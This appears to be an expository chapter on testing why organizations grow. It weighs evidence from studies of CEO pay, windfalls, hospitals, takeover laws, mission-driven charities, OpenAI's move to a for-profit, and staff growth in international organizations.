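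Some firms may both pay well and expand often. To partly account for this, Bebchuk and Grinstein also compared each CEO's pay with the figure three years earlier. In all six years, pay had risen more at firms where the number of shares had grown more, and the link was statistically significant in five.

Dividends provide another check, because they reward shareholders while taking money out of the firm. CEOs earned more after the share price had risen, but in 28 of 34 tests their pay had no significant link with dividends. Pay also didn't fall significantly after firms shrank, so a CEO seems to risk little by expanding and later retreating. (An insignificant result can also mean that the data contained too few large reductions to show an effect.)

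This incentive can be strong. Bebchuk and Grinstein imagine a CEO who receives 1% of the firm's shares in each of two periods and can double the number of shares by buying another firm. Suppose the firm is worth $1 billion, so each grant is worth $10 million without the purchase. If a purchase between the grants lowers the value of every share by 20%, the first grant falls to $8 million, but the second is 1% of a company worth $1.6 billion, or $16 million. The CEO gains $4 million, while existing shareholders lose a fifth of their money. With these numbers, the CEO gains from any purchase that lowers the share value by less than a third.

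The study establishes that growth tends to precede higher pay, which is necessary for pay to be the motive for expansion but not sufficient. Boards may have good reasons to pay more once a firm is larger, and CEOs who already own many shares lose more from a bad purchase.

### Pay for size or pay for talent

Large firms might also pay more because they compete for able managers. This is the basis of a model by Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* A CEO whose talent raises a firm's value by 1% adds $10 million to a firm worth $1 billion, and $1 billion to a firm worth $100 billion. The largest firm therefore outbids the others for the best CEO, the next largest gets the next best, and so on down the ranking. In the simplest version of the model, pay satisfies

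w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n)

Here S(n) is the size of the nth largest firm, T(n) is the talent of the nth best CEO, w(n) is that CEO's pay, and C measures how strongly talent affects a firm's value. The primes denote the change from one rank to the next. So the extra pay for a slightly better CEO equals the extra value the CEO adds to a firm of that size.

Tiny differences in talent can then produce large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th best CEO with the best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns more than six times as much. They also found that the sixfold rise in US CEO pay between 1980 and 2003 matched a sixfold rise in the value of large companies. Gayle and Miller, using data from two periods spanning 60 years, traced most of the rise in executive pay to growth in firm size. Their explanation was that large firms have come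 to pay a higher premium for managers, and that managers' interests conflict more with shareholders' in large firms, which changes the kind of contract needed.

In Gabaix and Landier's model, a CEO gains nothing by enlarging the firm, because pay depends on talent, which a merger doesn't change. The model therefore predicts that a CEO's pay won't rise when the firm grows by accident, for instance because a flood puts its main competitor out of business, whereas pay for size predicts that it will.

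| Event | Boards pay for size | Firms compete for talent |
|---|---|---|
| One firm doubles in size and keeps its CEO | The CEO gets a raise | Pay hardly changes |
| One firm doubles in size and replaces its CEO | The new CEO earns more than the old one | The new CEO earns more and is more talented |
| One firm shrinks and keeps its CEO | Pay falls, unless boards refuse to cut it | Pay hardly changes |
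| Other large firms double in size and this one doesn't | Pay at this firm stays the same | Pay at this firm rises, because other firms offer more |

Bebchuk and Grinstein found that the pay of CEOs who stayed rose with the size of the firm. This could reflect pay for size itself, but the growth was not accidental, so it could also reflect competition for talent. In Gabaix and Landier's model, talent means what the market expects from a manager's record, and completing a large acquisition changes that record. A larger firm also has more to lose if its CEO leaves, which helps the CEO in negotiations. Competition for talent also predicts the absence of pay cuts after firms shrank, so that finding doesn't settle the question. Accidental changes in size would be better evidence because they don't reflect the CEO's ability.

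### Investment as well as profit

Even well-paid managers may privately lose from investment, because a new factory means more people to supervise and more that can go wrong. Aggarwal and Samwick therefore warned against relying only on the link between incentives and performance.

This simplified version of their model uses invented numbers. An investment of I brings a profit of I − I²/200, which is highest when I is 100. The manager receives a share of the profit and also privately gains or loses the equivalent of one cent for every dollar invested.

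| Effect of investment on the manager | Manager's share of profit | Investment chosen | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private gain | 5% | 120 | 48 |
| Private gain | 10% | 110 | 49.5 |
| Private loss | 5% | 80 | 48 |
| Private loss | 10% | 90 | 49.5 |

Doubling the manager's share raises profit from 48 to 49.5 whether the manager is an empire builder or a reluctant investor, so shares and profits alone don't reveal which type the manager is. The two can be told apart by their investment, because the empire builder invests less after the change and the reluctant investor invests more.

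Shares may also differ because some boards face managers who are keener to build empires, and offer them larger shares to restrain them. In the full model the restraint is incomplete, so these firms invest more and perform worse. Investment and performance again move in opposite directions if managers gain privately from investment, and in the same direction if they lose from it. This holds only among firms with equally good opportunities, since better opportunities can raise both investment and performance.

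Aggarwal and Samwick applied it to 2,227 US firms between 1993 and 2001. They calculated how much each firm's top executives would gain, through their shares and options, from a $1,000 rise in the firm's value, which averaged $76. They compared this figure with the firm's investment in buildings and equipment and with the ratio of its market value to its assets. When executives stood to gain $100 more per $1,000 than at other times in the same firm, the investment rate was 1.7 percentage points higher, against an average of 26.3%, and the ratio was 0.14 higher, against an average of 2.18. Because both rose, Aggarwal and Samwick concluded that managers tend to invest too little.

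This is evidence against empire building through ordinary investment. It is weaker evidence about acquisitions, because the investment figures covered only a firm's own spending on buildings and equipment. The conclusion also depends on allowing for each firm's opportunities. A firm with excellent prospects would invest more and be worth more, and it might also give its executives more shares. Aggarwal and Samwick used cash flow to measure these prospects, which it does imperfectly. They also mention a smaller study by Hennessy and Levy, with 808 observations, that did find evidence of empire building. Hennessy and Levy treated being a founder as a sign of a taste for empire and didn't examine how well the firms performed.

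### Cash from lawsuits

A windfall by definition leaves a firm's opportunities unchanged, which makes them easier to allow for. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, began with 110 companies that had won or lost legal awards in the 1980s. They discarded cases in which the verdict might have changed a firm's prospects, for example by restraining a competitor, and kept only awards that were large compared with the firm's income. That left 11 winners, most of which had sued over past events or products they no longer made.

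The median award was worth 22% of the firm's assets. Investors valued the median firm at about half the book value of its assets, which suggests that the firm had few good uses for the money. Managers who cared only about the owners' profit would have paid out most of the award, but these managers mostly did not.

| What happened after the award | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Acquisitions | 101% |
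| Rise in annual investment | 6% |
| Rise in dividends | 0% |
| Rise in share repurchases | 15% |
| Rise in cash pay of the top three executives | 16% |
| Rise in long-term debt | 15% |

(The figures are separate medians, and firms also borrowed and had other income, so they don't add up to 100%.)

The firms in the most trouble bought businesses they knew nothing about. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collector. UNC Resources, a uranium producer, went into pilot training and turbine repairs. Several firms soon sold or closed what they had bought. By the simplest of three measures, the median firm was worth $31 million less after three years than it would have been if it had put its investment money in an account paying 10%.

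The top three executives at the median firm received 84% more cash in the years after the award than in a similar period before it. Blanchard and colleagues doubted that this was a reward for winning the case, because they thought lawyers deserve the credit for a courtroom victory.

The managers seem to have wanted security more than size. Ten of the 11 firms closed or retired some operations after the award, compared with four before it. When firms bought back shares, they usually bought them from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers. The three firms that made no significant acquisitions all disappeared in mergers within three years. A firm holding a lot of cash attracts buyers more than one that has spent it on assets such as oil wells. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers wanted their firms to stay independent with themselves in charge. This security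 was a private payoff, and acquisitions were one way to get it.

The study covered only eleven firms, and many of them were in financial trouble when the money arrived. It also had no comparison group of similar firms without an award. It is good evidence that threatened managers will spend a windfall on their own survival, but weak evidence about managers of healthy firms.

### New public money for hospitals

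Hospitals allow a larger test, because for-profit, private nonprofit and government hospitals operate in the same market. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied 397 Californian hospitals from 1987 to 1995, 85 of them government-owned at the start. In 1990 the state began to make extra payments to hospitals that treated many poor patients. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from uninsured patients and those on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Qualifying hospitals received $240 to $1,052 for each day of care they gave a Medicaid patient. An average hospital just below the threshold could gain $3 million a year by crossing it.

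For hospitals that already treated many poor patients, much of this money was a windfall. If their managers cared more about poor patients than other managers did, they should have spent more of it on improving those patients' care. If the managers were empire builders, they should have spent it on staff and buildings.

Private hospitals, both nonprofit and for-profit, mainly added the money to their financial assets. NBER's *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care* (2000), a summary of the study, puts the total at several billion dollars over five years and reports that virtually none of it paid for more staff, equipment or other medical resources. Both kinds of private hospital also sought the Medicaid patients who now brought in extra money. Government hospitals' share of Medicaid patients fell from over 42% to 29% in five years, while their share of uninsured patients, who brought in much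 less, rose from 38% to 48%.

Government hospitals couldn't keep the windfall, because local governments cut their subsidies by an average of $100 for every $100 the hospitals received. The hospitals' managers had nothing extra to spend, so the result is little evidence of what those managers wanted.

The private hospitals' savings are hard to interpret because a reserve can protect future patients or protect managers from difficult cuts. But saving the money counts against the simple prediction that managers use spare money to enlarge the organization.

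The result for nonprofits may also hold only in competitive markets. In a companion paper, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan found that nonprofits responded more strongly to the new payments in areas with many for-profit hospitals, probably because of competition. In *Rural Hospital Ownership, Medical Service Provision, Market Mix, and Spillover Effects*, Horwitz and Nichols found that rural nonprofits were more likely than for-profit hospitals to offer unprofitable services and responded less to changes in profitability.

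Governments also do not always take back all of a windfall. *The Impact of the Affordable Care Act* (Duggan, Gupta and Jackson, 2019) found that when California later extended Medicaid to more people, federal money again replaced some local funding. But this time government hospitals gained most. Their revenue per bed rose by nearly 20%, compared with 8% for private hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *California hospitals record higher profits under Medicaid expansion, study finds*.

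A more recent study, *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), looks at changes in ownership instead of budgets. It followed 258 US public hospitals that passed into private control between 2000 and 2018. If public managers had kept unnecessary posts for their own benefit, a new owner intent on profit should have cut those posts. Full-time staff fell by 8% on average, according to *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). Many of the cuts were to managers, medical technicians and back-office workers, while the number of nurses didn't change.

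The cuts among managers and office staff are consistent with slack in the public hospitals. But admissions fell by 8.5% under the new owners, so the number of staff per patient hardly changed. The hospitals also treated fewer Medicaid patients. The lost jobs may have included some that benefited managers and some that served patients whom a profit-seeking owner didn't want.

### Managers safe from takeover

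Takeovers are supposed to restrain empire builders. If managers waste money, the share price falls, and a buyer can acquire the firm cheaply and replace them. If managers prefer larger firms, removing the threat of takeover should therefore lead their firms to expand.

In the 1980s many US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used these laws in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). A state's law protected firms incorporated there, wherever their factories were, so two factories in the same town could belong to firms with different protection. Because such factories share a local economy, comparing them largely removes the bias that would arise if states passed the laws when their local economies were already changing.

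Protected firms opened fewer new plants than before and closed fewer old ones. Wages rose, especially for white-collar workers, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that many managers prefer a quiet life, in which they avoid the effort of starting new operations and the conflict of closing old ones or holding down pay.

Earlier work by the same two economists, cited by Aggarwal and Samwick, found that takeovers became much less common after the laws passed, and that firms partly made up for the weaker threat by strengthening managers' pay incentives. Without that adjustment, the effects might have been larger. The count of new plants doesn't show whether protected managers expanded by buying other firms, as the lawsuit winners did.

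Boards picked by the CEO seem to have a different effect. The study summarized by The Journalist's Resource found that they were associated with more investment, but it compared periods within a CEO's career, so the CEO's confidence and experience were also changing. The takeover laws are better evidence of cause because they came from outside the firm.

There is good evidence that private payoffs influence how managers run firms, but much weaker evidence that they are a general cause of growth. Higher pay after expansion gives CEOs a reason to grow, and the lawsuit winners show what some managers do when their independence is in danger. Managers who are already safe may prefer to leave things as they are, which would also explain why Aggarwal and Samwick found too little investment. An investigator should ask what the managers of a particular firm stood to gain from growth, and whether anything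 threatened them. If their pay didn't depend on size and nobody could easily remove them, private payoffs are a poor explanation for why the firm built many new factories.

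## Testing for pursuit of the mission

Tests for selection, political demand and private payoffs can miss those causes, so finding little sign of them isn't enough to conclude that an organization grew for the sake of its mission. The means-seeking hypothesis also predicts what managers will do when the mission is complete or when there is a cheaper way to achieve it.

### Officials who care about the work

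Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, sorted officials into five types, only two of which are purely selfish. Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want security and convenience. The other three combine self-interest with loyalty to something larger. Zealots are loyal to one narrow policy. Downs's example, in an earlier summary of the theory, *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), was Billy Mitchell, who campaigned for military aircraft. Advocates are loyal to a whole organization, and statesmen to society.

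Zealots are the clearest candidates for means-seeking because they seek power partly to carry out their policy, though Downs thought they also enjoy it for its own sake. Advocates are harder to classify. An admiral who fights for the navy's budget may believe the country needs more ships, or may simply be loyal to the navy. That loyalty would continue even if the country no longer needed a navy.

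Agencies also have a reason to hire people who care more about the work than the public does. Canice Prendergast's *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) starts from the difficulty of paying officials by results. A social worker on a fixed salary has little reason to investigate a difficult case unless they care how it turns out. An agency can therefore benefit from hiring someone who cares about clients more than taxpayers do, even if that person is sometimes too generous. Tax inspectors' clients would rather not be investigated, so the best recruit for that job may be somewhat hostile to them.

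Such hiring can make an agency larger than the public wants without anyone gaining personally. In the earlier model of an official who chooses a budget, suppose the public puts a weight of 10 on the mission, while the official puts a weight of 12 on it and receives no private payoffs. The public would choose a budget of 100, but the official chooses 144. The extra 44 is means-seeking, although taxpayers would reasonably object to it.

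*Pro-social motivation, effort and the call to public service* (Banuri and Keefer, 2015) found that people who care about a mission work harder for it. Banuri and Keefer gave about 1,700 Indonesian students some money and let them donate any part of it to the Indonesian Red Cross. The students then spent two minutes moving sliders on a computer screen, a deliberately dull task that raised money for the same charity but earned them nothing. Those who had donated more moved more sliders, even after Banuri and Keefer adjusted for how well each student did the task when paid. Students who had committed to working for the Ministry of Finance were more generous than students at a comparable university who had not yet chosen a job.

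Senior officials are harder to study. *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants* (Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 Pakistani officials, run during a training course they needed for promotion, and analyzes the choices of 929 of them. Each official picked two national priorities from a list of nine. Education was the most popular (63%), followed by health (36%). They then divided an imaginary budget between their two priorities ten times, as the relative cost of funding each one changed.

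For 81% of the officials, the two priorities were complements, meaning that when one became cheaper, they spent a smaller share of the budget on it and kept the two more nearly in balance. Few officials behaved like zealots, and only 1% gave either of their chosen priorities more than 82% of the weight. The instructions told officials to think of the country and not their department, but police officers were still more likely to choose law and order. They may have joined the police because they cared about it, come to care about it through their work, or found their department's interests hard to put aside.

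The officials chose consistently enough to suggest that they have real views about policy. But the money was hypothetical, and they were dividing a fixed budget, so they could not ask for more. Naseer and colleagues also could not connect the choices to decisions the officials made at work.

Evidence that people care about a mission does not show that their commitment caused growth. A hospital with hundreds of devoted nurses may open a new wing because a politician promised one. A devoted manager may also have no influence over the budget, or may think that better training would help more than extra staff. One could test whether commitment drives growth by comparing an agency before and after someone less committed replaces a retiring zealot. If the sponsor's wishes, the tasks and the pay scheme stay the same but the agency requests less money, the zealot's commitment was probably driving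 the earlier requests. Such cases are rare, so investigators usually have to rely on what an organization does when serving its mission conflicts with growing.

### When the mission is complete

The completion test is to observe what an organization does once it has achieved its mission. The best-known case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. Volunteers in about 3,000 local chapters collected donations for its March of Dimes campaign, which by the early 1950s brought in tens of millions of dollars a year. The foundation spent about $233 million on patient care between 1938 and 1955. It also paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine and for the huge trial that tested it.

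On April 12, 1955, the scientists who ran the trial announced that the vaccine worked. The United States had nearly 58,000 cases of polio in 1952 and fewer than 6,000 in 1957. The foundation stayed open, and in July 1958 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that it would take up birth defects and arthritis. It also dropped infantile paralysis from its name. O'Connor's reason was that its volunteers, fundraisers and scientists could be just as useful against other conditions. The foundation still exists as the March of Dimes and works on the health of mothers and babies.

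The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation before it had settled on a new cause. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he expected it to find one, partly because many volunteers already saw it as more than a polio charity. Their enthusiasm, rather than private gain, may explain why the foundation survived. The staff had jobs to protect, but the unpaid volunteers also wanted it to continue.

Freedom to Marry, by contrast, closed after achieving its goal. The lawyer Evan Wolfson launched it in 2003 to win same-sex couples the right to marry throughout the United States, and its annual budget grew into the millions of dollars. When the Supreme Court established that right on June 26, 2015, Wolfson said that the organization was a campaign with a single goal and would close now that it had won. It spent the following months recording its methods for other campaigns and shut down in February 2016.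 It could easily have found more to do, since same-sex couples still could not marry in most countries and many American states still allowed employers to fire people for being gay. Wolfson thought this work was important but left it to other groups.

Closing after achieving the mission is stronger evidence about why an organization grew than continuing is. Suppose 30% of organizations that grew as a means to their mission would close on achieving it, compared with 3% of those that grew because of private payoffs. Closing then favors means-seeking by a likelihood ratio of 10, while continuing favors private payoffs by a ratio of only 0.97/0.7, or about 1.4. If even devoted people usually carry on, an organization's continuing is weak evidence about why it grew.

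The polio foundation's new causes did not serve the mission it had before it grew, so its survival after 1958 wasn't means-seeking for that mission. But most of its growth came earlier, during years of worsening epidemics, when it was paying for patients' care and for a vaccine. That growth looks like means-seeking, whatever kept the foundation open later. Polio work also remained after the vaccine, because thousands of patients still needed care and the foundation went on to support Albert Sabin's oral vaccine.

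Closing can also have other causes. Many of Freedom to Marry's donors cared specifically about marriage and would probably have stopped giving, so donor demand also predicts that it would shrink. The timing is better evidence, because Wolfson announced the closure at once, before a loss of funds could force it. Staff at a winning campaign can also find new jobs fairly easily, so they have less to lose by acting on principle. Age may matter as well. Downs expected bureaus to care less about performing their functions and more about maintaining themselves as they age, and the polio foundation was 20 years old when it changed course, while Freedom to Marry was 12 when it won. Both cases are famous because of what the organizations did after they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often successful organizations close.

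A government agency often cannot close itself, and most missions, such as lending library books, have no end. In these organizations, an investigator can check what happens when a project ends, such as a census or a temporary relief program, and whether managers release the staff or look for something to keep them busy.

### When another body could do it better

The cheaper-means test, which applies even if the mission never ends, is whether managers hand over work and its funding when another organization could do the work better. Suppose the town library spends $40,000 a year on a homework club for 100 children, and the local school could serve 150 children for the same amount. If the librarians care only about helping children find information, they should suggest that the school take over the club and its budget. If they suggest that the school run the club while the library keeps the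 $40,000, the offer is much weaker evidence of their devotion to the mission.

Handing over routine or unpleasant work, as in the food stamps case, is weak evidence. The most informative case is one in which managers give up prestigious work that they enjoy.

A refusal to hand over work is often hard to interpret because people disagree about who would do it better. The librarians might argue that children who come for the club also borrow books. New Zealand's Department of Labour had a similar argument for keeping its employment service. An investigator should look for an estimate of costs or quality that managers saw before refusing, preferably one they commissioned themselves. If they accepted that the other body would do better but still refused, means-seeking is a poor explanation.

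One can also apply the test when an organization grows, which gives more direct evidence of what caused the growth. For example, if a tax office hired 200 inspectors, one can check whether anyone first compared hiring them with buying a better computer system. Managers who want to collect more tax have a reason to make the comparison and to accept the result even if it means fewer staff, while managers who want a larger office would rather avoid it. But a manager who never thought of the computer system would look like one who avoided the comparison, so the best evidence is that managers received a proposal for the alternative and rejected it.

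OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set itself a test of this kind in its April 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can. An organization that wanted AGI to benefit the world, and did not mind who built it, could sensibly make that promise. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values, so it could always find a reason not to help.

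### Missions that stretch

As with the early Post Office, almost any growth will pass both tests if the mission is broad enough. If the polio foundation existed to protect children's health, birth defects were the next task. Freedom to Marry's closing in 2016 looks premature if its mission was to make gay people equal citizens. Whether an organization passes can therefore depend on who describes its mission, and managers usually describe it themselves after the fact.

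The obvious reply is to use a mission written down before the growth, such as the purposes clause of a charity's founding document or the statute that created an agency. Managers can't adjust a text from ten years ago to fit this year's budget. Roosevelt announced the polio foundation as a campaign against one disease, so a move into arthritis is a change of mission. This reply works well when the text states an achievable goal, as it did for polio and marriage.

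The test works badly when the text of the mission sets no limit. An agency with a statutory mission to promote public health can justify a budget of any size. Unlike a firm, it has no profit figures to show whether an expansion helped. An official pursuing the mission and one who only wants a larger agency could cite the same sentence of the statute to support the same budget request.

Organizations can also amend the text. OpenAI (2025) quotes two versions of its purpose in a court filing. The certificate of December 2015 committed it to provide funding for research, development and distribution of AI technology, and to seek to open source that technology for the public benefit "when applicable". The amended certificate of April 2020 made its purpose to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and replaced the promise about open source with one to seek to "distribute" the technology.

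The change greatly affects the test. An organization that exists to fund research can fund as much as its donors will pay for, whereas one that exists to ensure that AGI turns out well for everyone may conclude that it has to build AGI first, which could take any amount of money. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, so that decision can't be judged against the 2020 certificate. The 2018 charter already used the broader wording and predates the decision, but it came after the founders' discussions of 2017. The 2015 certificate predates both, but its wording may never have captured what the founders wanted. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, they had concluded before they founded OpenAI that someone other than Google should develop AGI.

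Fixing the mission in advance prevents managers from inventing a purpose afterwards, but the investigator still has to choose between documents, and sometimes between a document and what people evidently meant by it. It is best to run the test with each plausible mission. If the growth counts as means-seeking only under the broadest mission, the evidence for means-seeking is weak.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote beforehand

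After creating the subsidiary, OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest $10 billion more. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had donated about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The case made public what several founders had written before the decision, including the private notes of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

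Some of this material fits means-seeking. By 2017 the founders were worried that AGI would take more money than donors would give, and the figures support this worry. In November 2017 Brockman noted that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, which is more than the roughly $133 million it received in donations from 2016 to 2020. A longer extract in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) shows that Brockman also thought more money would not make them move faster just then, so the shortage he worried about was mostly in the future.

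Other notes are consistent with a motive of private payoff. In September 2017 Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also complained that Musk's terms would ruin the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". In November, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice to be making billions and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit. A founder who cared only about the mission would be unlikely to write these things, so the notes are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich. They don't establish that this is why OpenAI became a for-profit, just as an official's devotion doesn't establish why an agency grew.

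The founders' messages to Musk are less useful than the private notes. Altman wrote to Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. In private, Brockman wrote that they could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because it would be a lie if they switched three months later. Even before a decision, people may write what their reader wants to hear. Private notes are better evidence, although the two sides in a lawsuit chose most of the extracts that became public.

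The founders also considered getting the money by raising more donations or by accepting Musk's proposal to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. Brockman's notes rank a for-profit with a public purpose first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something else third, and he preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. Rejecting Tesla could have served the mission, since the founders did not want one person to control AGI, but it also preserved their own control and their chance of getting rich. The cheaper-means test can't separate these motives here, because nobody knows whether Tesla would have been a better way to achieve the mission.

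Private gain may even have been a means to the mission. According to the same notes, Altman cared most about getting the best results, and was willing to work out a for-profit structure if Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would be unhappy in a nonprofit. If losing them would have crippled the project, keeping them content served the mission, as paying salaries does. Altman could then have been means-seeking in offering a for-profit structure, even though Brockman wanted it partly for the money.

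### What they said afterwards

By the time of the lawsuit, everyone involved had a great deal to gain from one version of events. In its January 2026 commentary, OpenAI presents the for-profit as necessary for the mission and insists that Brockman and Sutskever would have stayed with the nonprofit if it could have raised enough money. The Miami Herald reported that when Musk's lawyer raised the $1 billion note at the trial, Brockman replied that the founders had by then recognized they needed a for-profit to support the mission. According to Local News Matters, Brockman also testified that he had paid nothing for his stake in the company, a stake worth close to $30 billion.

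These explanations may be true, but Brockman would have given much the same answer whether or not he had wanted the money, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Musk's account deserves the same skepticism, since he runs a competing AI company. According to notes of a September 2017 call, he asked how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company that would remain essentially philanthropic. OpenAI also points out that its nonprofit now owns shares worth about $130 billion. That is relevant to whether the mission benefited, but nobody could have known it in 2019, so it is weak evidence of why they made the decision.

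The verdict does not settle the matter either. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours, the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that this let the jurors avoid deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its mission and profited from doing so. The Decoder (2026) noted that the jury's answers on the verdict form covered only the time limit. Musk said he would appeal.

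On this record, the founders' wish for more capital was at least partly means-seeking. They expected to need the money for a project they had already agreed on, and they were discussing how to raise it before a for-profit existed that could enrich them. It is much less clear why the growth took a form that made some of them so rich. Investors would hardly have put in billions without the prospect of a return, so their shares were a cost of raising the money. Brockman's shares brought in no money, although OpenAI may have needed to offer shares to keep people whom rivals wanted to hire. The best evidence would be a 2018 document in which the founders considered a for-profit that gave investors a return but gave the founders only a salary, and explained why they accepted or rejected it.

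## Weighing the tests together: staff growth in international organizations

Private notes like those of OpenAI's founders rarely become public, so an investigator usually has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. International organizations are a good case to practice on because bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have written missions, and their member states together act as the sponsor. *Staff growth in international organizations* (Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu, 2007) examined 27 international organizations using data from 1950 to 2001.

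### Staff and membership

Three of the 27 organizations had gained few or no members, so the main analysis covers the other 24. Their staff grew by 3.2% a year on average, while the number of member states grew by 2.5%. Dividing the two rates gives an elasticity of 1.28, meaning that staff grew by 1.28% for each 1% increase in membership.

Vaubel and colleagues also estimated the elasticity from 817 yearly observations together, with an equation of this form:

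ln(staff) = a + b × ln(members) + controls

The elasticity, b, was 1.36, so an organization that doubled its membership would have about 2.6 times as many staff. With an elasticity of 1, it would have exactly twice as many.

The organizations behind the average differed widely. The trade body GATT, later the World Trade Organization, grew from 35 staff in 1953 to 368 in 2001. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had slightly fewer staff in 1999 than in 1963, although its membership had risen from 106 to 175. An earlier version of the study, *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (2003), also analyzed each organization separately. Having more members was associated with significantly more staff in 14 of the 24 organizations and significantly fewer in six.

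Staff would also grow if member states gave an organization more to do, so the researchers tried to control for tasks. For the IMF and two parts of the World Bank, they counted agreements, projects or programs. For the European Union, they counted directives, court decisions and similar output. For the rest, they looked for long periods in which staff numbers differed from what membership predicted, and checked whether a change in tasks could explain the difference. They found such a change in only four organizations, including the International Labour Organization (ILO), which gained a training center in 1965. The study has no measure of tasks for the other 16, which include the UN refugee agency, UNHCR. UNHCR grew faster than any other body in the sample, and its work depends heavily on how many people are fleeing their homes.

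The high elasticity also depends on how one treats time. Staff and membership both rose during most of the period, so the estimated effect of membership can include the effect of anything else that was rising. For example, if staff grew by 0.7% a year for some unrelated reason and otherwise kept pace with membership, they would still grow by 3.2% a year. When Vaubel and colleagues added a time trend, the elasticity fell to 1.02. It fell to 0.92 when they allowed for conditions in each year, and to between 0.39 and 0.82 when they allowed for the staff an organization already had. Removing the trend may also remove some of the growth caused by ambitious officials, if they expanded their organizations steadily. But without knowing what caused the trend, one can't be confident that staff grow more than in proportion to membership.

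### Why the study infers weak control

Vaubel and colleagues expected a larger membership to weaken control over officials. Suppose that supervising an organization properly would cost one state $1 million a year in effort and save the members $10 million in total. With five equal members, each would save $2 million, so any one of them would have reason to do the work. With 50, each would save only $200,000, so none would. In their review of the research, *The Political Economy of International Organizations*, Dreher and Lang (2016) also point out that a government that monitors does all the work but gets only part of the benefit.

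An elasticity above 1 does not by itself establish weak control, as the 2007 article acknowledges. Coordination gets harder as an organization grows, since 10 people can form 45 pairs and 20 people can form 190, so staff could grow faster than membership even under perfect supervision. But states that join later tend to be smaller, which should make staff grow more slowly than membership.

The researchers therefore looked at the share of the budget paid by the largest contributor, usually the United States. A state that pays a third of the budget has more reason to watch it than one that pays a sixth, so a larger share should go with fewer staff. At first they found the opposite, which they thought was probably because the US began to watch more closely under President Reagan, while its share was falling. When they counted the US share only in years with a Republican president, a larger share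 did go with fewer staff. This result held when they added a time trend but not when they controlled for each year's conditions, perhaps because a new president affects nearly all the organizations at once. They took the result as evidence that member states have trouble controlling these organizations.

But a Republican president may have wanted the organizations to do less. If the US had wanted the same work and supervised it more closely, staff would have fallen while output held steady. If it had wanted less work, both would have fallen. The study lacks output figures for most organizations, so it can't separate the two explanations.

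Weak control lets officials add staff but doesn't explain why they want to. Under lax oversight, an official devoted to public health could hire more doctors, and one who wanted a grander department could hire more deputies.

### What the data can exclude

Selection is the easiest of the four explanations to rule out as the main cause. Every organization in the analysis still existed around 2000, so any that shrank and closed earlier are missing. Another nine could not or would not supply figures. These gaps may have distorted the average. But the pooled estimate compares each organization with itself over time, and when other organizations disappear, that doesn't by itself add staff to the ones that remain.

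Private payoff is consistent with the rapid growth before 1985. Vaubel and colleagues cite earlier findings that some international organizations paid at least 50% more after tax than member states paid comparable officials. Such salaries give staff a good reason to protect their jobs, but the study did not test whether officials earned more or advanced faster when their organization grew. Private payoff fits the later years less well, since average staff growth fell from 4.6% a year before 1985 to 1.2% afterwards. Vaubel and colleagues conclude that there is no "iron law" of bureaucratic growth.

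The data can't exclude means-seeking either. Cheaper travel and expanding trade may have created more work that only an international body could do, and the study's measures of tasks are too crude to show it. Earlier research by Vaubel provides some evidence against this. It found that IMF staff numbers did not follow members' payments problems, and that World Bank staff numbers did not follow the number of new loans. But loans differ greatly in the work they require, so their number is a poor measure of need.

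Political demand best explains the timing. From 1986 the US cut its contributions to the UN, the FAO and the WHO. It had also left the UN's education and science body, UNESCO, whose staff fell from 3,171 in 1985 to 2,348 in 1999. Vaubel and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to US influence. But they also report that growth in civilian government employment in 18 rich countries fell from 3.2% a year before 1985 to 0.6% afterwards, so governments seem to have also become less willing to pay for staff of any kind.

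UNHCR's recent history also suggests that its sponsors drive its staffing levels. The Jerusalem Post's *UNHCR to face major budget, staff cuts* reports that its budgeted posts will fall from 16,126 in 2025 to 8,540 in 2027, although global displacement is forecast to reach a record next year. The US gave over $800 million in 2025 and about $110 million this year. The actual staff cut is smaller because many of the posts were never filled. Still, the loss of donors' money is shrinking UNHCR while the need for its work grows.

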